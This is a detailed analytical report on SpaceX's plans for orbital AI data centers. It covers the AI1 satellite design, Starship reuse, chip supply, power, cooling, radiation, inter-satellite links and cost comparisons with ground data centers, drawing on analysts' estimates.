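SpaceX showed the AI1 design in June 2026. The satellite is to be 20 meters tall and about 70 meters across with its solar panels open, slightly more than the wingspan of a Boeing 747. SpaceX's illustration shows large solar arrays and a central radiator to remove heat from the chips.

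AI1's 120 kilowatts would run about 60 chips if each used as much power as a chip in Colossus II. That is far more than Starcloud's single chip, but SpaceX would need nearly 6,700 of these satellites to match the 0.8 gigawatts that xAI had on the ground at the end of 2025. It is unclear which chips AI1 will carry.

At SpaceX's target of 70 kilowatts per ton, AI1 would weigh about 14 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. To reach the merger memo's figure of 10 kilograms, SpaceX would have to cut the satellite's weight by 30% or get more power from the same weight.

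AI1 is designed for a dawn-dusk orbit, which is almost always in sunlight, but about half of the satellites in SpaceX's March example would use 30-degree orbits, which spend more time in Earth's shadow. SpaceX told the FCC that it would design different versions of the hardware for different orbits, so AI1 may suit only part of the constellation.

### What SpaceX told investors

In its June prospectus, SpaceX expected to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028", five years before the FCC's first deadline. That date does not fit well with Musk's forecast in the merger memo that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing by February 2029 at the latest, because SpaceX would have little more than a year after its first deployment to make orbital computing cheaper than data centers on the ground.

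SpaceX also warned that repairing the satellites would be impractical, so a failed power supply or cooling pump could disable dozens of working chips.

It also warned that the satellites might wear out before their chips. The owner of a data center on the ground can sell old chips or keep using them for as long as customers will pay, but SpaceX would lose the chips with the satellite. If satellites last five years, the loss may be modest, because SpaceX already spreads the cost of its servers on the ground over five or six years. The loss would be larger if demand for computing kept older chips valuable for longer.

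SpaceX's most important warning to investors was that orbital computing would make economic sense on a large scale only if the company could reuse the whole Starship rocket.

### How far Starship has come

Starship has two stages. The first, the booster, lifts the rocket through the thick lower atmosphere and then returns to the launch site. By the end of 2025, SpaceX had used mechanical arms on the launch tower to catch three boosters and had flown two of them again.

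The upper stage is harder to reuse. It has to reach orbit, survive re-entry at more than 7 kilometers a second, land, and be ready to fly again without long repairs to its heat shield. By the end of 2025, SpaceX had not flown any upper stage twice, and every one that survived re-entry had come down in the ocean. SpaceX has little experience with this problem from Falcon, because it discards Falcon's upper stage on every flight.

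SpaceX had also practiced releasing dummy Starlink satellites from Starship on the rocket's tenth and eleventh flights, in August and October 2025, but its path was too low for the satellites to stay in orbit.

Starship's twelfth test flight took place in May 2026, seven months after the eleventh. SpaceX was still testing the rocket that autumn. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) includes an Associated Press photograph of Starship returning to Earth after a test flight on 14 November. It is unclear whether, by early December, Starship had delivered a working payload to orbit or reused an upper stage.

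A first AI satellite in 2028 would not require full reuse of Starship. SpaceX could launch a few satellites, discard the upper stages, and count the cost as research spending. But to launch 100,000 satellites, it would have to build 1,700 upper stages if it used each one only once.

### Terafab and the supply of chips

SpaceX proposes to address the shortage of chips with Terafab, an enormous chip plant. Musk raised the idea in November 2025 for Tesla, which he expected to need more chips than its suppliers could provide. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that its partners in the project had no firm obligation to go through with it.

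That is a serious weakness, because making advanced chips takes specialized machines and years of experience that SpaceX does not have. If a partner withdrew, SpaceX could not quickly replace the partner's engineers with money alone. It would have to compete with other AI companies for chips from existing manufacturers, as xAI already does.

The plant would also have to be many times larger than a very big modern chip plant, which processes about 100,000 silicon wafers a month, or 1.2 million a year. The 35 million wafers that Nishball and colleagues estimated for 100 gigawatts equal the yearly output of 29 such plants. One of these plants could supply chips for about 3.4 gigawatts a year, enough for roughly 29,000 AI1 satellites. SpaceX would need almost nine of them to launch 250,000 satellites a year.

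If SpaceX launches its first AI satellites in 2028, they will almost certainly carry chips from other companies' factories rather than from Terafab. Chip plants usually take several years to build, and then more time to reduce defects enough to be profitable.

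## Power, heat, radiation and links: can a data center work in orbit?

A satellite can collect enough sunlight to run AI chips and radiate enough heat to keep them cool. It is much harder to do both at the weight Musk assumed in the merger memo, or to join thousands of satellites into a machine that can train a large model.

The calculations below mostly use a satellite that delivers 100 kilowatts to its chips, slightly less than the 120 kilowatts planned for AI1. *AsterMind V1* (2026) gives the rating of one NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, as 140 kilowatts.

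### Sunlight and solar panels

The Earth bulges at the equator, and the gravity of the bulge slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. In a sun-synchronous orbit, the plane turns about one degree a day, matching the Earth's movement around the Sun. A satellite that starts above the line between day and night therefore stays near it all year.

Papers differ on how high such a satellite must fly to avoid Earth's shadow completely. Marcy treats orbits at about 500 kilometers as always sunlit, and Gaalema and colleagues do the same for 600 to 1,000 kilometers. Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, chose an altitude of 1,600 kilometers.

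The standard shadow formula, given in Turyshev (2026), *Orbital Data Centers*, supports the higher altitude. At 650 kilometers, as in Google's Suncatcher design, a satellite would spend up to 20 minutes of each 98-minute orbit in shadow around one solstice, or nearly five hours a day. Nishball and colleagues' maximum of 35 minutes a day is therefore too low for those weeks. Over the whole year, the satellite would be in shadow about 4% of the time.

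A satellite could stop computing while in Earth's shadow or run on batteries, which would be heavy. At the middle of Turyshev's ranges for battery performance, 20 minutes of storage would weigh nearly 4 kilograms per kilowatt, while the merger memo allows 10 kilograms per kilowatt for the entire satellite. In SpaceX's 30-degree orbits, shadows last about 35 minutes on most laps. Computing through them would take about 6.5 kilograms of storage per kilowatt and roughly 60% more solar panels to recharge the batteries.

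Sunlight near the Earth delivers 1,361 watts per square meter. At Marcy's assumed efficiency of 25%, a panel produces 340 watts per square meter, so generating 100 kilowatts takes 294 square meters, slightly more than a tennis court. Turyshev, a physicist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, allows for electrical losses, other equipment on the satellite, imperfect pointing and years of wear. He gets 564 square meters, which is almost twice as much but still practical.

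SpaceX said in its prospectus that solar panels in space can generate "more than five times the energy per unit area" of panels on the ground. The table shows typical sunlight in three cities, averaged over day and night for a whole year, as a check on this claim. A panel in Suncatcher's orbit would receive a yearly average of about 1,310 watts of sunlight per square meter.

| Panels on the ground | Average sunlight, watts per square meter | Advantage of orbit |
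|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, turning to follow the Sun | 340 | 3.9 times |
| Phoenix, fixed | 270 | 4.9 times |
| New York, fixed | 190 | 6.9 times |
| Berlin, fixed | 135 | 9.7 times |

The claim is therefore true for much of the United States and Europe but not for the sunny deserts where developers prefer to build large solar farms. Google's engineers give a similar figure, saying a panel in orbit can produce up to eight times the energy of one on the ground at middle latitudes. In SpaceX's 30-degree orbits the advantage would be about a third smaller.

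Electricity output in orbit also increases somewhat less than sunlight does, because solar cells work less well when hot and space has no air to cool them. Gaalema and colleagues expect the cells in their design to run at about 66°C. Ordinary silicon cells that convert 20% of sunlight at 25°C convert less than 16% at 85°C.

### Getting rid of heat

On the ground, air or water carries heat away from the chips. A satellite is surrounded by vacuum, so it can cool itself only by giving off infrared radiation. Nearly all the electricity its chips use turns into heat, so a satellite with 100 kilowatts of computing has to radiate at least 100 kilowatts.

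The power that a surface radiates is

P = εσAT⁴

where P is the power in watts, A is the area in square meters and T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The emissivity, ε, compares the surface with a perfect radiator, which has an emissivity of 1. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

At 330 kelvins, or 57°C, a surface with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 605 watts per square meter. Radiating 100 kilowatts of heat takes 165 square meters of surface, or 83 square meters of panel that radiates from both sides. Temperature makes a large difference because radiated power is proportional to the fourth power of absolute temperature.

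| Radiator temperature | Watts per square meter, each side | Double-sided panel for 100 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | 413 | 121 m² |
| 330 K (57°C) | 605 | 83 m² |
| 350 K (77°C) | 766 | 65 m² |
| 400 K (127°C) | 1,306 | 38 m² |

Engineers can't take full advantage of this, because the chips must be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow to it. Gaalema and colleagues give 105°C as the limit for Nvidia's chips and estimate that the chips have to slow down if the liquid coolant is warmer than about 60°C.

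Hotter chips also waste more electricity. By the same paper's estimates, raising the coolant from 45°C to 60°C increases the energy needed to produce each token (a word or part of a word) by 29%. The warmer radiator needs 17% less area per watt, but it has to shed 29% more heat for the same amount of text, so it ends up about 7% larger. The solar panels have to be 29% larger. These estimates are rough because they extrapolate from one published operating point for an Nvidia chip, but they suggest that running the radiators hotter may not save any weight.

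Real radiators must also be larger than the formula suggests, because they absorb some heat from the Sun and the Earth. If the absorbed heat equals 20% of what the radiator gives off, the area has to increase by 25%, and at 40% it has to increase by 67%. Turyshev's main example needs 250 square meters of radiating surface per 100 kilowatts, or 125 square meters of double-sided panel. Radiators also have to handle peak loads. AI1's chips can draw up to 150 kilowatts, according to James (2026), in *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft*. Radiating that much heat at 330 kelvins would require 124 square meters of double-sided panel, even without absorbed heat.

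All these radiators are smaller than the solar panels the same satellite would need, so heat is a serious design problem but not a reason to think orbital data centers impossible. The radiators' weight matters more than their size. The Next Web points out that the cold of space is no help if the radiators weigh more than the servers. The radiators also have to survive small pieces of debris, which can puncture their coolant pipes. Dividing a radiator into sections with separate valves limits the damage but adds weight.

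### How heavy the satellites would be

Engineers can compare designs by specific mass, the kilograms of satellite needed for each kilowatt delivered to the chips. The merger memo implies 10 kg/kW. The table compares that figure with those for AI1, published designs and a satellite already in service.

| Design | Kilograms per kilowatt | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bargatin and colleagues' tethered chain | 5 | Concept |
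| Gaalema and colleagues' combined panel | 8.9 | Concept |
| Merger memo | 10 | Target |
| AI1 | 14 | Planned |
| Starlink V2 Mini | 21 | In orbit, without AI chips |
| Turyshev's model | 34–59 | Calculated from typical spacecraft parts |

The two lightest designs save weight by using the same parts for several purposes. Gaalema and colleagues would build a satellite from about 16,000 panels, each 1.7 meters square and providing one kilowatt. Solar cells cover the front of each panel, and the back is a flat, sealed chamber of water vapor that spreads heat from the chips and radiates it into space at about 35°C. The chamber also supports the solar cells, so they need no separate frame. The whole satellite would be 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long, provide 16 megawatts and weigh about 150 tons.

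Each square meter of the panel would weigh 3.15 kilograms, including the solar cells, chips and radiator. The newest solar arrays on the International Space Station weigh about 6 kilograms per square meter without chips or a radiator. Nobody has built the proposed panel, and the design assumes that manufacturers will develop custom versions of every component. At 150 tons, the satellite would also be too heavy for the current version of Starship, which SpaceX designed to lift 100 tons.

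In the tethered design, thousands of small computers hang in a chain several kilometers long, which gravity keeps vertical. Each unit weighs 10 kilograms and provides 2 kilowatts. Bargatin and colleagues assign 2 kilograms to two round solar panels and 5 kilograms to a radiator, leaving about 3 kilograms for the chips and everything else. That looks like too little, because they want about 20 millimeters of water and aluminum around the electronics to block radiation. Even if the shield were all water and used the full 3 kilograms, it would cover only 0.15 square meters, the surface of a cube 16 centimeters on each side.

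Turyshev's model predicts a much higher mass because it uses mid-range values for existing types of equipment. If he is right, a million tons of satellites would provide 17 to 29 gigawatts instead of the 100 in Musk's memo. His result may be too pessimistic for a company that mass-produces satellites. Google's engineers estimate that a Starlink V2 Mini weighs 575 kilograms and has panels that generate about 28 kilowatts, or 21 kilograms per kilowatt. An AI satellite would need radiators and chips that Starlink lacks, but it could do without most of Starlink's antennas.

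The lightest values in the same model are a better test of SpaceX's targets. The model's best solar arrays produce 165 watts per kilogram, so a kilowatt takes 6.1 kilograms before any losses. At 330 kelvins, a radiator weighing 2 kilograms per square meter adds 1.7 kilograms. The frame, thrusters, lasers, shielding and chip housings add at least 7 kilograms, which brings the total to at least 14.8, close to AI1's 14.

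AI1's target therefore looks achievable, but only with almost no batteries and equipment close to the best available in every category. Reaching the memo's 10 kilograms would take even lighter equipment, or a design that combines parts as Gaalema and colleagues propose.

### Radiation and failed chips

Charged particles in space wear out a chip's insulating layers as the total dose builds up, and a single particle can change a stored number or crash a program.

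Google tested both effects by exposing its Trillium TPU and a server to a proton beam at a laboratory in California. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. It estimates that a chip in Suncatcher's orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimeters of aluminum, would absorb about 150 rads (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or 750 over five years. The chip's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, nearly three times the five-year dose. The one chip that received 15,000 rads suffered no permanent failure from the accumulated dose.

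This is good evidence that modern AI chips can survive the total radiation dose from five years in low orbit. It is weaker evidence about the effects of single particles, because a proton beam does not reproduce the heavier nuclei in cosmic rays.

Radiation is stronger in higher orbits. At 1,600 kilometers, where sunlight is continuous, Bargatin and colleagues expect about 1,000 rads a year even behind their thicker shield. After two years there, a chip like Google's would reach the dose at which its memory malfunctioned. They note that ordinary graphics chips survived 6,000 rads in NASA tests, though some had to restart. Designers therefore have to choose between a lower orbit that spends a little time in shadow and a higher one with much more radiation. The highest orbits in SpaceX's March example, at about 1,000 kilometers, lie between the two.

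The temporary errors are a bigger problem for training. Google's chip made about one silent error, a wrong result that nothing flags, for every 17 rads. At the expected dose, that is about nine a year per chip, or one or two a day for a satellite with 60 chips. If the satellite were answering questions, each error would probably spoil one answer at most, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that one request in 3 million would fail.

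But a group of 100,000 chips, like the first Colossus installation, would make a silent error every 36 seconds. Chips that train a model together share their results, so one wrong number can spread to all of them. About once per 44 rads, the chips also had a memory error that they could detect but not correct. Across 100,000 chips, such an error would interrupt training every minute and a half. Google's engineers say the effect on training needs more study.

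Software can reduce the damage. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, such as memory that corrects its own errors, repeated calculation of the most important results, and regular saved copies from which a program can restart. All of these use computing power or time. A training run interrupted every 90 seconds would spend most of its time restarting, so saved copies would not be enough.

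Some chips will also fail permanently, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare chips the simplest solution. If a satellite lost 14% to 27% of its chips over five years, as failure rates on the ground suggest, it would have to start with 116 to 137 kilowatts of chips to have 100 kilowatts left.

It may be better to let a satellite's computing capacity decline as chips fail, since its solar panels also lose 5% to 25% of their output over its life and fewer working chips need less power. SpaceX plans to test chips thoroughly before launch, which should catch many early failures, and to send work to other satellites when hardware fails. Moving work should be practical in a large constellation, since a 100-kilowatt satellite is only 0.01% of a one-gigawatt network. Repairs in orbit might extend a satellite's life, but *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data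 Centers* (2026) points out that they would not reduce the radiator area or weight it needs.

### Links between satellites

In a common form of training, each group of chips works on different examples and calculates how the model's numbers should change. The groups then combine their results before starting the next step, so a slow connection delays them all.

The largest models have about a trillion such numbers, which take up roughly 2 terabytes. Sending that much data takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, the speed of Starlink's lasers, and 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits per second. A training run can involve many thousands of steps, so although real systems divide and compress the data, they still need very fast links. The text of a question and its answer is usually a few kilobytes, which even a slow link can carry in a fraction of a second.

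Google's satellites would fly close together because laser beams spread as they travel. At long range, doubling the distance cuts the light reaching the receiver to a quarter. Starlink's lasers work over distances up to about 5,400 kilometers. Over much shorter distances, enough light arrives to use equipment that sends many colors through the same telescope, each carrying its own data. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that 24 colors could carry 9.6 terabits per second over distances up to about 300 kilometers.

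A laboratory bench test reached 800 gigabits per second in each direction, a twelfth of that speed, over a short distance. The test supports the basic idea, but it did not involve keeping telescopes aligned on two moving satellites.

Neighboring satellites in Google's group of 81 would be roughly 100 to 200 meters apart. They would follow natural orbits that bring the group back to nearly the same shape after each lap. In a simulation, the Earth's uneven gravity disturbed the formation so little that thrusters would have to correct a satellite's speed by less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the group's center. The main simulation leaves out smaller forces such as air drag, and nobody has flown so many satellites this close together.

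The group is also small by the standards of AI training. If each satellite had AI1's 120 kilowatts, all 81 could run about 5,100 chips of the kind in Colossus II. Running 100,000 chips would take nearly 1,600 satellites. At Google's spacing, they would fit within about 4.5 kilometers of the center, but AI1 is 70 meters across, so two of them 100 meters apart could have only 30 meters between their panels, which is too close to fly safely.

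In SpaceX's example, satellites in each ring are about 4 kilometers apart, close enough for Google's faster links. But satellites in different rings would constantly drift past one another, because higher ones take longer to circle the Earth, so a stable group of 1,600 neighbors would have to stretch 6,400 kilometers along a single ring. Light takes 21 milliseconds to travel that far, thousands of times longer than it takes to cross a building, so SpaceX would probably need a different formation to train large models.

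There is also an argument for training in orbit. Turyshev notes that long training runs with data loaded in advance need little contact with the ground, whereas services for people on Earth depend on it throughout. This advantage matters for work such as processing large amounts of video, but not much for a chatbot, because text needs so little link capacity.

### Which workloads could run in orbit

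A single satellite the size of AI1 could probably answer requests with a large model, since it would have nearly as much power as an NVL72 rack. It would not need Google's fast links, because all the chips running the model could be on board. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that 512 of their one-kilowatt panels, connected by copper wires, could serve 256 users at once with a very large model. The tethered design is less suitable. Bargatin and colleagues assume models of about 10 gigabytes that fit on one unit, and the largest models are about 200 times that size.

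The table compares three kinds of work with the closest tests so far.

| Work | Closest test in orbit | What nobody has shown in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests with a small model | Starcloud in 2025 and Google in 2026 | Reliable operation for several years |
| Answering requests with one of the largest models | Small models on single chips | About 100 kilowatts of computing, with radiators to match, on one light satellite |
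| Training one of the largest models | Starcloud's training of a model on one chip | Close formations, links of about 10 terabits per second and control of errors across many satellites |

SpaceX names inference as an example of the work its satellites would do, and that is the sensible place to start. AI1 is still a large step from current tests, since it is to provide 120 kilowatts and Google's prototype generates at most one. Closing that gap mainly requires larger and lighter versions of equipment that already works in space. Training xAI's largest models in orbit would also depend on satellite formations and laser links that Google has tested only in simulations and on a laboratory bench.

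## Would computing in orbit cost less than on the ground?

With the rockets and satellites available in 2026, computing in orbit would cost roughly three times as much as computing on the ground. Most analysts expect the gap to narrow but disagree about whether it will close in the early 2030s, around 2040 or later. The timing depends as much on how light and cheap SpaceX can make its satellites as on how cheaply Starship can launch them.

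### What the comparison includes

AI chips cost a company about the same wherever it uses them, so the consulting firm Bain & Company assumes equal chip costs per kilowatt. It then compares the other costs of computing in orbit (satellites, launches and operations) with those on the ground (land, buildings, power equipment, cooling and electricity).

In July 2026 Deutsche Bank's analysts estimated that everything in a data center except the chips would cost about six times as much in orbit as on the ground, according to 龙's *5年内逼近，10年内超越地面数据中心！这家投行搭了太空数据中心的成本模型*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The bank allows $21 billion for the chips in a one-gigawatt data center. Adding that amount to both the orbital and ground costs reduces the ratio to 3.3.

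Another consulting firm, BCG, estimates that orbital data centers would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as ground ones today, and about 1.5 times as much after a decade of realistic progress. Brendan Lynch, an analyst at Barclays, puts the five-year cost of a gigawatt at $51 billion in orbit and $16 billion on the ground, according to 董, in *巴克莱：太空数据中心成本是地面三倍，十年内难撼传统玩家*. His ground figure is lower than Deutsche Bank's cost for the chips alone, so he probably left the chips out.

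Estimates of ground costs also vary widely. Turyshev uses $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt for buildings, power and cooling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that a new one-gigawatt site might cost nearly $100 billion, about half of it for computing equipment. That would leave around $50,000 per kilowatt for everything else. In The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap*, the analyst Brendan Burke expects rising ground costs to help close the gap.

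### Launch compared with electricity

A simple first test is to compare the cost of launching one kilowatt of computing with the cost of powering it on the ground. Over five years, one kilowatt running continuously uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours (5 × 8,760). At 8 cents each, that costs $3,504. The price is close to the Texas industrial rate implied by Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*

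The table shows the launch cost for satellites of different weights.

| Satellite weight per kilowatt | At $200 per kg | At $1,000 per kg | At $2,700 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | $2,000 | $10,000 | $27,000 |
| 30 kg | $6,000 | $30,000 | $81,000 |
| 50 kg | $10,000 | $50,000 | $135,000 |

Only the lightest satellite at the lowest launch price costs less to launch than the electricity would cost on the ground. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, about the grid price in major US markets, five years of power costs $6,570 per kilowatt, so launching the satellite that weighs 30 kilograms per kilowatt also costs less than the electricity at $200 per kilogram. At AI1's planned 14 kilograms per kilowatt, the break-even launch price is $250 per kilogram if power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $469 if it costs 15 cents.

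The highest launch price in the table is a fifth lower than the list price of a full Falcon 9, which Turyshev calculates at $3,360 per kilogram. The middle price is closer to what a launch costs SpaceX. *AsterMind V1* cites analyses that put the recurring cost of a rocket with a reusable first stage below $1,000 per kilogram. Van Berkel expects Starship to reach $200 per kilogram.

As part of SpaceX, xAI could get launches at cost instead of paying the list price, which would save it more than $33,000 per kilowatt for AI1. But the combined company saves money only if SpaceX could not have sold those launches to someone else. Otherwise, SpaceX gives up as much revenue as xAI saves.

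This test leaves out the costs of building the satellite and of buildings and cooling on the ground. Google's engineers made a similarly narrow comparison when they suggested that launch prices might fall below $200 per kilogram in the mid-2030s. *The $200/kg Threshold* notes that Google did not claim this would make an orbital data center cheaper overall.

### What satellites may cost per kilogram

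Turyshev's study includes more of the costs. Orbit can compete only if

(L + B) × m + C ≤ G

where L is the cost of launching a kilogram, B is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite, and m is the satellite's weight in kilograms per kilowatt. C is the cost per kilowatt of data links and operations, and G is the cost per kilowatt of a ground data center without its chips.

SpaceX could spend at most $500 per kilogram on building and launching a satellite if it weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt and has to match a ground cost of $20,000 per kilowatt, even if links and operations were free. Turyshev's full range of ground costs gives limits of $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. Falcon 9's list price, for launch alone, is 3.4 to 13.5 times these limits. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on links and operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

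The satellite's weight per kilowatt matters most. At AI1's 14 kilograms per kilowatt, SpaceX could spend about $710 to $2,860 per kilogram on building and launching the satellite and still match the same ground costs. If Starship launched for $200 per kilogram, at least $510 per kilogram would be left to build the satellite. Turyshev's conclusion that general computing for users on Earth is uncompetitive therefore applies to satellites much heavier per kilowatt than the one SpaceX plans.

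He identifies several conditions that would change the result. Satellites would have to be light, long-lived, cheap to build and launch, and busy nearly all the time, and they would have to exchange little data with the ground. Large simulations and offline video rendering would suit them better than services that constantly use data stored on Earth.

Turyshev sees better prospects for two other uses. Satellites can process images taken in space and send down only the useful parts. A communications network can also add some computing to satellites it already needs, so revenue from computing does not have to cover the cost of the whole spacecraft. SpaceX would get part of the second advantage by relaying data through Starlink, but would still have to build and launch separate satellites for the chips.

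### Sending data to and from the ground

A data center on Earth can exchange data by cable all day, but a satellite that sends data to the ground by laser needs a station in view and a clear sky. Turyshev gives the example of a 200-gigabit-per-second laser with a station in view 20% of the time, using four stations that each have clear skies half the time. After other losses, the average rate is about 26 gigabits per second. Doubling the number of stations would add only about 6%, because at least one of the four usually has clear skies already.

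For a one-megawatt satellite running at 80% of capacity, this allows 14.8 gigabytes of data for every kilowatt-hour of computing, which is plenty for a chatbot. If a question and its answer take up 10 kilobytes, the link could carry about 1.5 million exchanges per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the chips would have only 2.4 joules for each answer, which one chip in Colossus II uses in little more than a millisecond. Real answers take much more computing, so the chips would reach their limit long before the link did.

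Tomaswick is therefore too pessimistic in concluding that limited bandwidth will keep orbital data centers from answering users' requests anytime soon. For text, delay is a bigger problem than bandwidth, because users won't wait for a satellite to pass over a ground station. SpaceX's plan to relay data through Starlink could solve that.

The limit matters more for work that moves large amounts of stored data. Transferring one petabyte (a million gigabytes) would take three and a half days at the average rate. Relaying it could also be expensive. At one cent per gigabyte, a customer using the full 14.8 gigabytes would pay almost 15 cents in relay charges per kilowatt-hour of computing, nearly twice the price of the electricity in Texas.

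### Why training would cost so much more

Van Berkel doubts that training in orbit can compete, but not because of launch costs. He uses the merger memo's 10 kilograms per kilowatt and a launch price of $200 per kilogram, which puts the cost of launching a gigawatt at $2 billion. He gives $35 billion to $60 billion for a ground data center. Both of his launch inputs are targets that nobody has reached. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt and $1,000 per kilogram, the launches would cost $40 billion. He does not estimate the cost of building the satellites.

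His main contribution is a calculation of how connections between satellites affect the cost of training. He compares 8,000 racks of chips on the ground with 8,000 satellites, each about as powerful as one rack. He measures each network by how much data can pass between its two halves each second. The ground network can carry 28,800 terabytes, while satellites arranged in a cube, each linked by laser to its six nearest neighbors, can carry 10 terabytes.

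Van Berkel estimates that training a model with a trillion adjustable numbers takes about 500,000 calculations for every byte that crosses between the halves. At 10 terabytes per second, the satellites could therefore do 5 billion billion calculations per second. The ground data center does about 2,000 billion billion, or 400 times as many. The satellites would spend nearly all their time waiting for data, so each training run would occupy them for far longer. Van Berkel estimates that training would cost more than 100 times as much in orbit as on the ground, but he calls this a rough indication.

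Van Berkel assumes lasers like Starlink's, and faster ones would change the result greatly. With the links Google proposes, about 100 times as fast, the cube could reach a quarter of the ground data center's speed. That estimate is probably still too optimistic, because common training methods send the data between the halves several times and every satellite along the way adds a delay.

Larger satellites would not solve the problem, because there would be fewer of them and so fewer links between the two halves. Van Berkel also considers dedicated switching satellites and new training methods, but he finds no obvious replacement for the step in which all the machines combine their results. He thinks even ten years is optimistic for cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit.

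Van Berkel gives each satellite in the cube six links and each rack on the ground 72, and each satellite link carries an eighth as much data as a ground link. Burke, by contrast, claims that satellites could form larger training clusters than any on Earth because lasers in space face less interference, but the number and capacity of the links limit van Berkel's network, not interference.

Answering requests avoids most of this problem if one satellite can hold the whole model. Van Berkel estimates that serving a trillion-parameter model to many users would take a handful of today's racks, and he expects more efficient chips to let one satellite do it. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) suggests that several satellites may have to share the work, because large services on the ground divide the stages of answering a request among different machines. In that case, SpaceX would need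 fast links between satellites for at least some of this work too.

### The cost of replacing satellites

When chips on the ground become obsolete, their owner can replace them and keep the building, cooling system and grid connection for 20 years or more. A satellite's owner has to replace the solar panels and radiators along with the chips about every five years.

Some satellites also fail early. Turyshev calculates that the cost of each unit of computing over five years would rise by 27% if 10% of satellites failed each year, and by 58% if 20% did. Starlink's record suggests that SpaceX could keep the rate below 10%, although failures of individual chips would add to the losses.

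He also estimates the cost of keeping old chips while newer ones improve by 20% a year. Together with a 10% failure rate, this raises the cost of useful computing in orbit by 93%. Chips on the ground become obsolete too, and if their owner also kept them for five years, the same formula would raise the ground cost by 58%. Orbit's disadvantage from these effects would then be about 22%. The gap would be larger if the owner on the ground replaced or sold the chips sooner.

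Robots might one day replace the computers in orbit and leave the solar panels in place. According to Tomaswick's report on a later paper by Turyshev, this would reduce the weight of replacement launches by 43% but the cost per calculation by only 10%, because the new chips and memory are so expensive. Replacing only the processors would cost 15% more per calculation than replacing all the computing equipment, because the old memory and network would slow the new processors down.

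According to Tomaswick, a one-gigawatt system would need 12,000 tons of new equipment a year, or 120 Starship flights carrying 100 tons each. Those launches would cost $1.2 billion a year at $100 per kilogram. Launching the same mass at Falcon 9's list price would cost about $40 billion, more than many estimates for building a gigawatt of capacity on the ground.

Lynch also cites the short life of satellites as one reason he expects no threat to existing data-center companies within ten years. He says orbital data centers also need radiation-hardened chips, which are more than 100 times slower than ordinary ones. This reason is weaker, because Google's tests suggest that ordinary AI chips can survive five years in low orbit.

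### The optimistic case

Deutsche Bank's model is the strongest optimistic estimate. Edison Yu and the bank's other analysts assume that Starship will steadily become more reusable and that SpaceX will introduce better satellites. The table shows their cost estimates for one gigawatt, excluding chips. The last column adds $21 billion for chips to both the orbital and ground costs.

| Year | Launch price per kg | Orbit, billions | Ground, billions | Orbit ÷ ground | Ratio with chips |
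|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1,429 | $115 | $20 | about 6 | 3.3 |
| 2029, with AI1 | $398 | $27 | $23 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2032, with AI2 | $170 | $15 | $25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Besides cheaper launches, the bank expects the cost of the satellite itself, without chips, to fall from $50,000 per kilowatt in 2027 to $13,000 in 2029. That drop accounts for about 40% of the total expected saving between those years.

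Deutsche Bank and Turyshev also differ most clearly on the cost of satellites. According to Tomaswick, Turyshev's later paper finds that orbit would still cost 19% to 29% more than the ground at a launch price of $100 per kilogram. Deutsche Bank finds orbit cheaper even at $170, so its result must depend on lighter, cheaper or longer-lasting satellites, or on higher costs on the ground. A budget of $13,000 per kilowatt would pay for building satellites at $325 per kilogram if they weighed Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt, or about $930 per kilogram at AI1's 14.

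The bank's comparison also seems to favor orbit because it counts the full cost of a ground data center in its first five years. Suppose $20.5 billion of the $25 billion in 2032 is for construction and the rest is for running costs. If the buildings and power equipment last 20 years and financing costs 10% a year, the ground data center costs about $16.5 billion over the first five years. The satellites cost about $20 billion at the same financing rate, because their owner must pay for them within five years. Orbit would then be about 20% more expensive instead of 40% cheaper.

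Other analysts give different launch prices at which computing in orbit could compete. One group, described by ForkLog, is even more optimistic than Deutsche Bank. Forethought compares computing in orbit with computing on the ground powered by different sources.

| Estimate | Launch price per kg | What orbit would match |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts cited by ForkLog | $500–1,000 | A ground data center, using a Starlink design adapted for computing |
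| Deutsche Bank | Between $170 and $398 | Ground costs without chips |
| Forethought | About $250 | Power generated off the grid |
| Google | About $200 | Electricity costs alone |
| Forethought | About $50 | The cheapest power on the ground |
| Turyshev's later paper | Below $100, if at all | Full costs at current electricity prices |

Higher electricity prices on the ground could also make orbit more competitive. Tomaswick reports that Turyshev, in a later paper, finds that costs would be equal at about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour. Industrial customers in California pay about 21 cents, so building there could still cost less than building in space.

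Some customers may pay extra for orbit anyway. BCG gives the example of customers whose data must not cross national borders, and estimates that satellites could win 10% to 15% of the world's AI data-center market by 2040. A company facing a seven-year wait for power might also pay more per calculation if satellites were available much sooner, but SpaceX would first have to show that it can build and launch them faster than others can build gas turbines or solar farms.

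### Musk's forecast after ten months

Musk predicted in the February 2026 merger memo that orbit would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. By early December, ten months later, SpaceX had apparently launched no AI satellites. Starcloud and Google had launched test satellites, but these were far too small to show that computing in space can be cheap.

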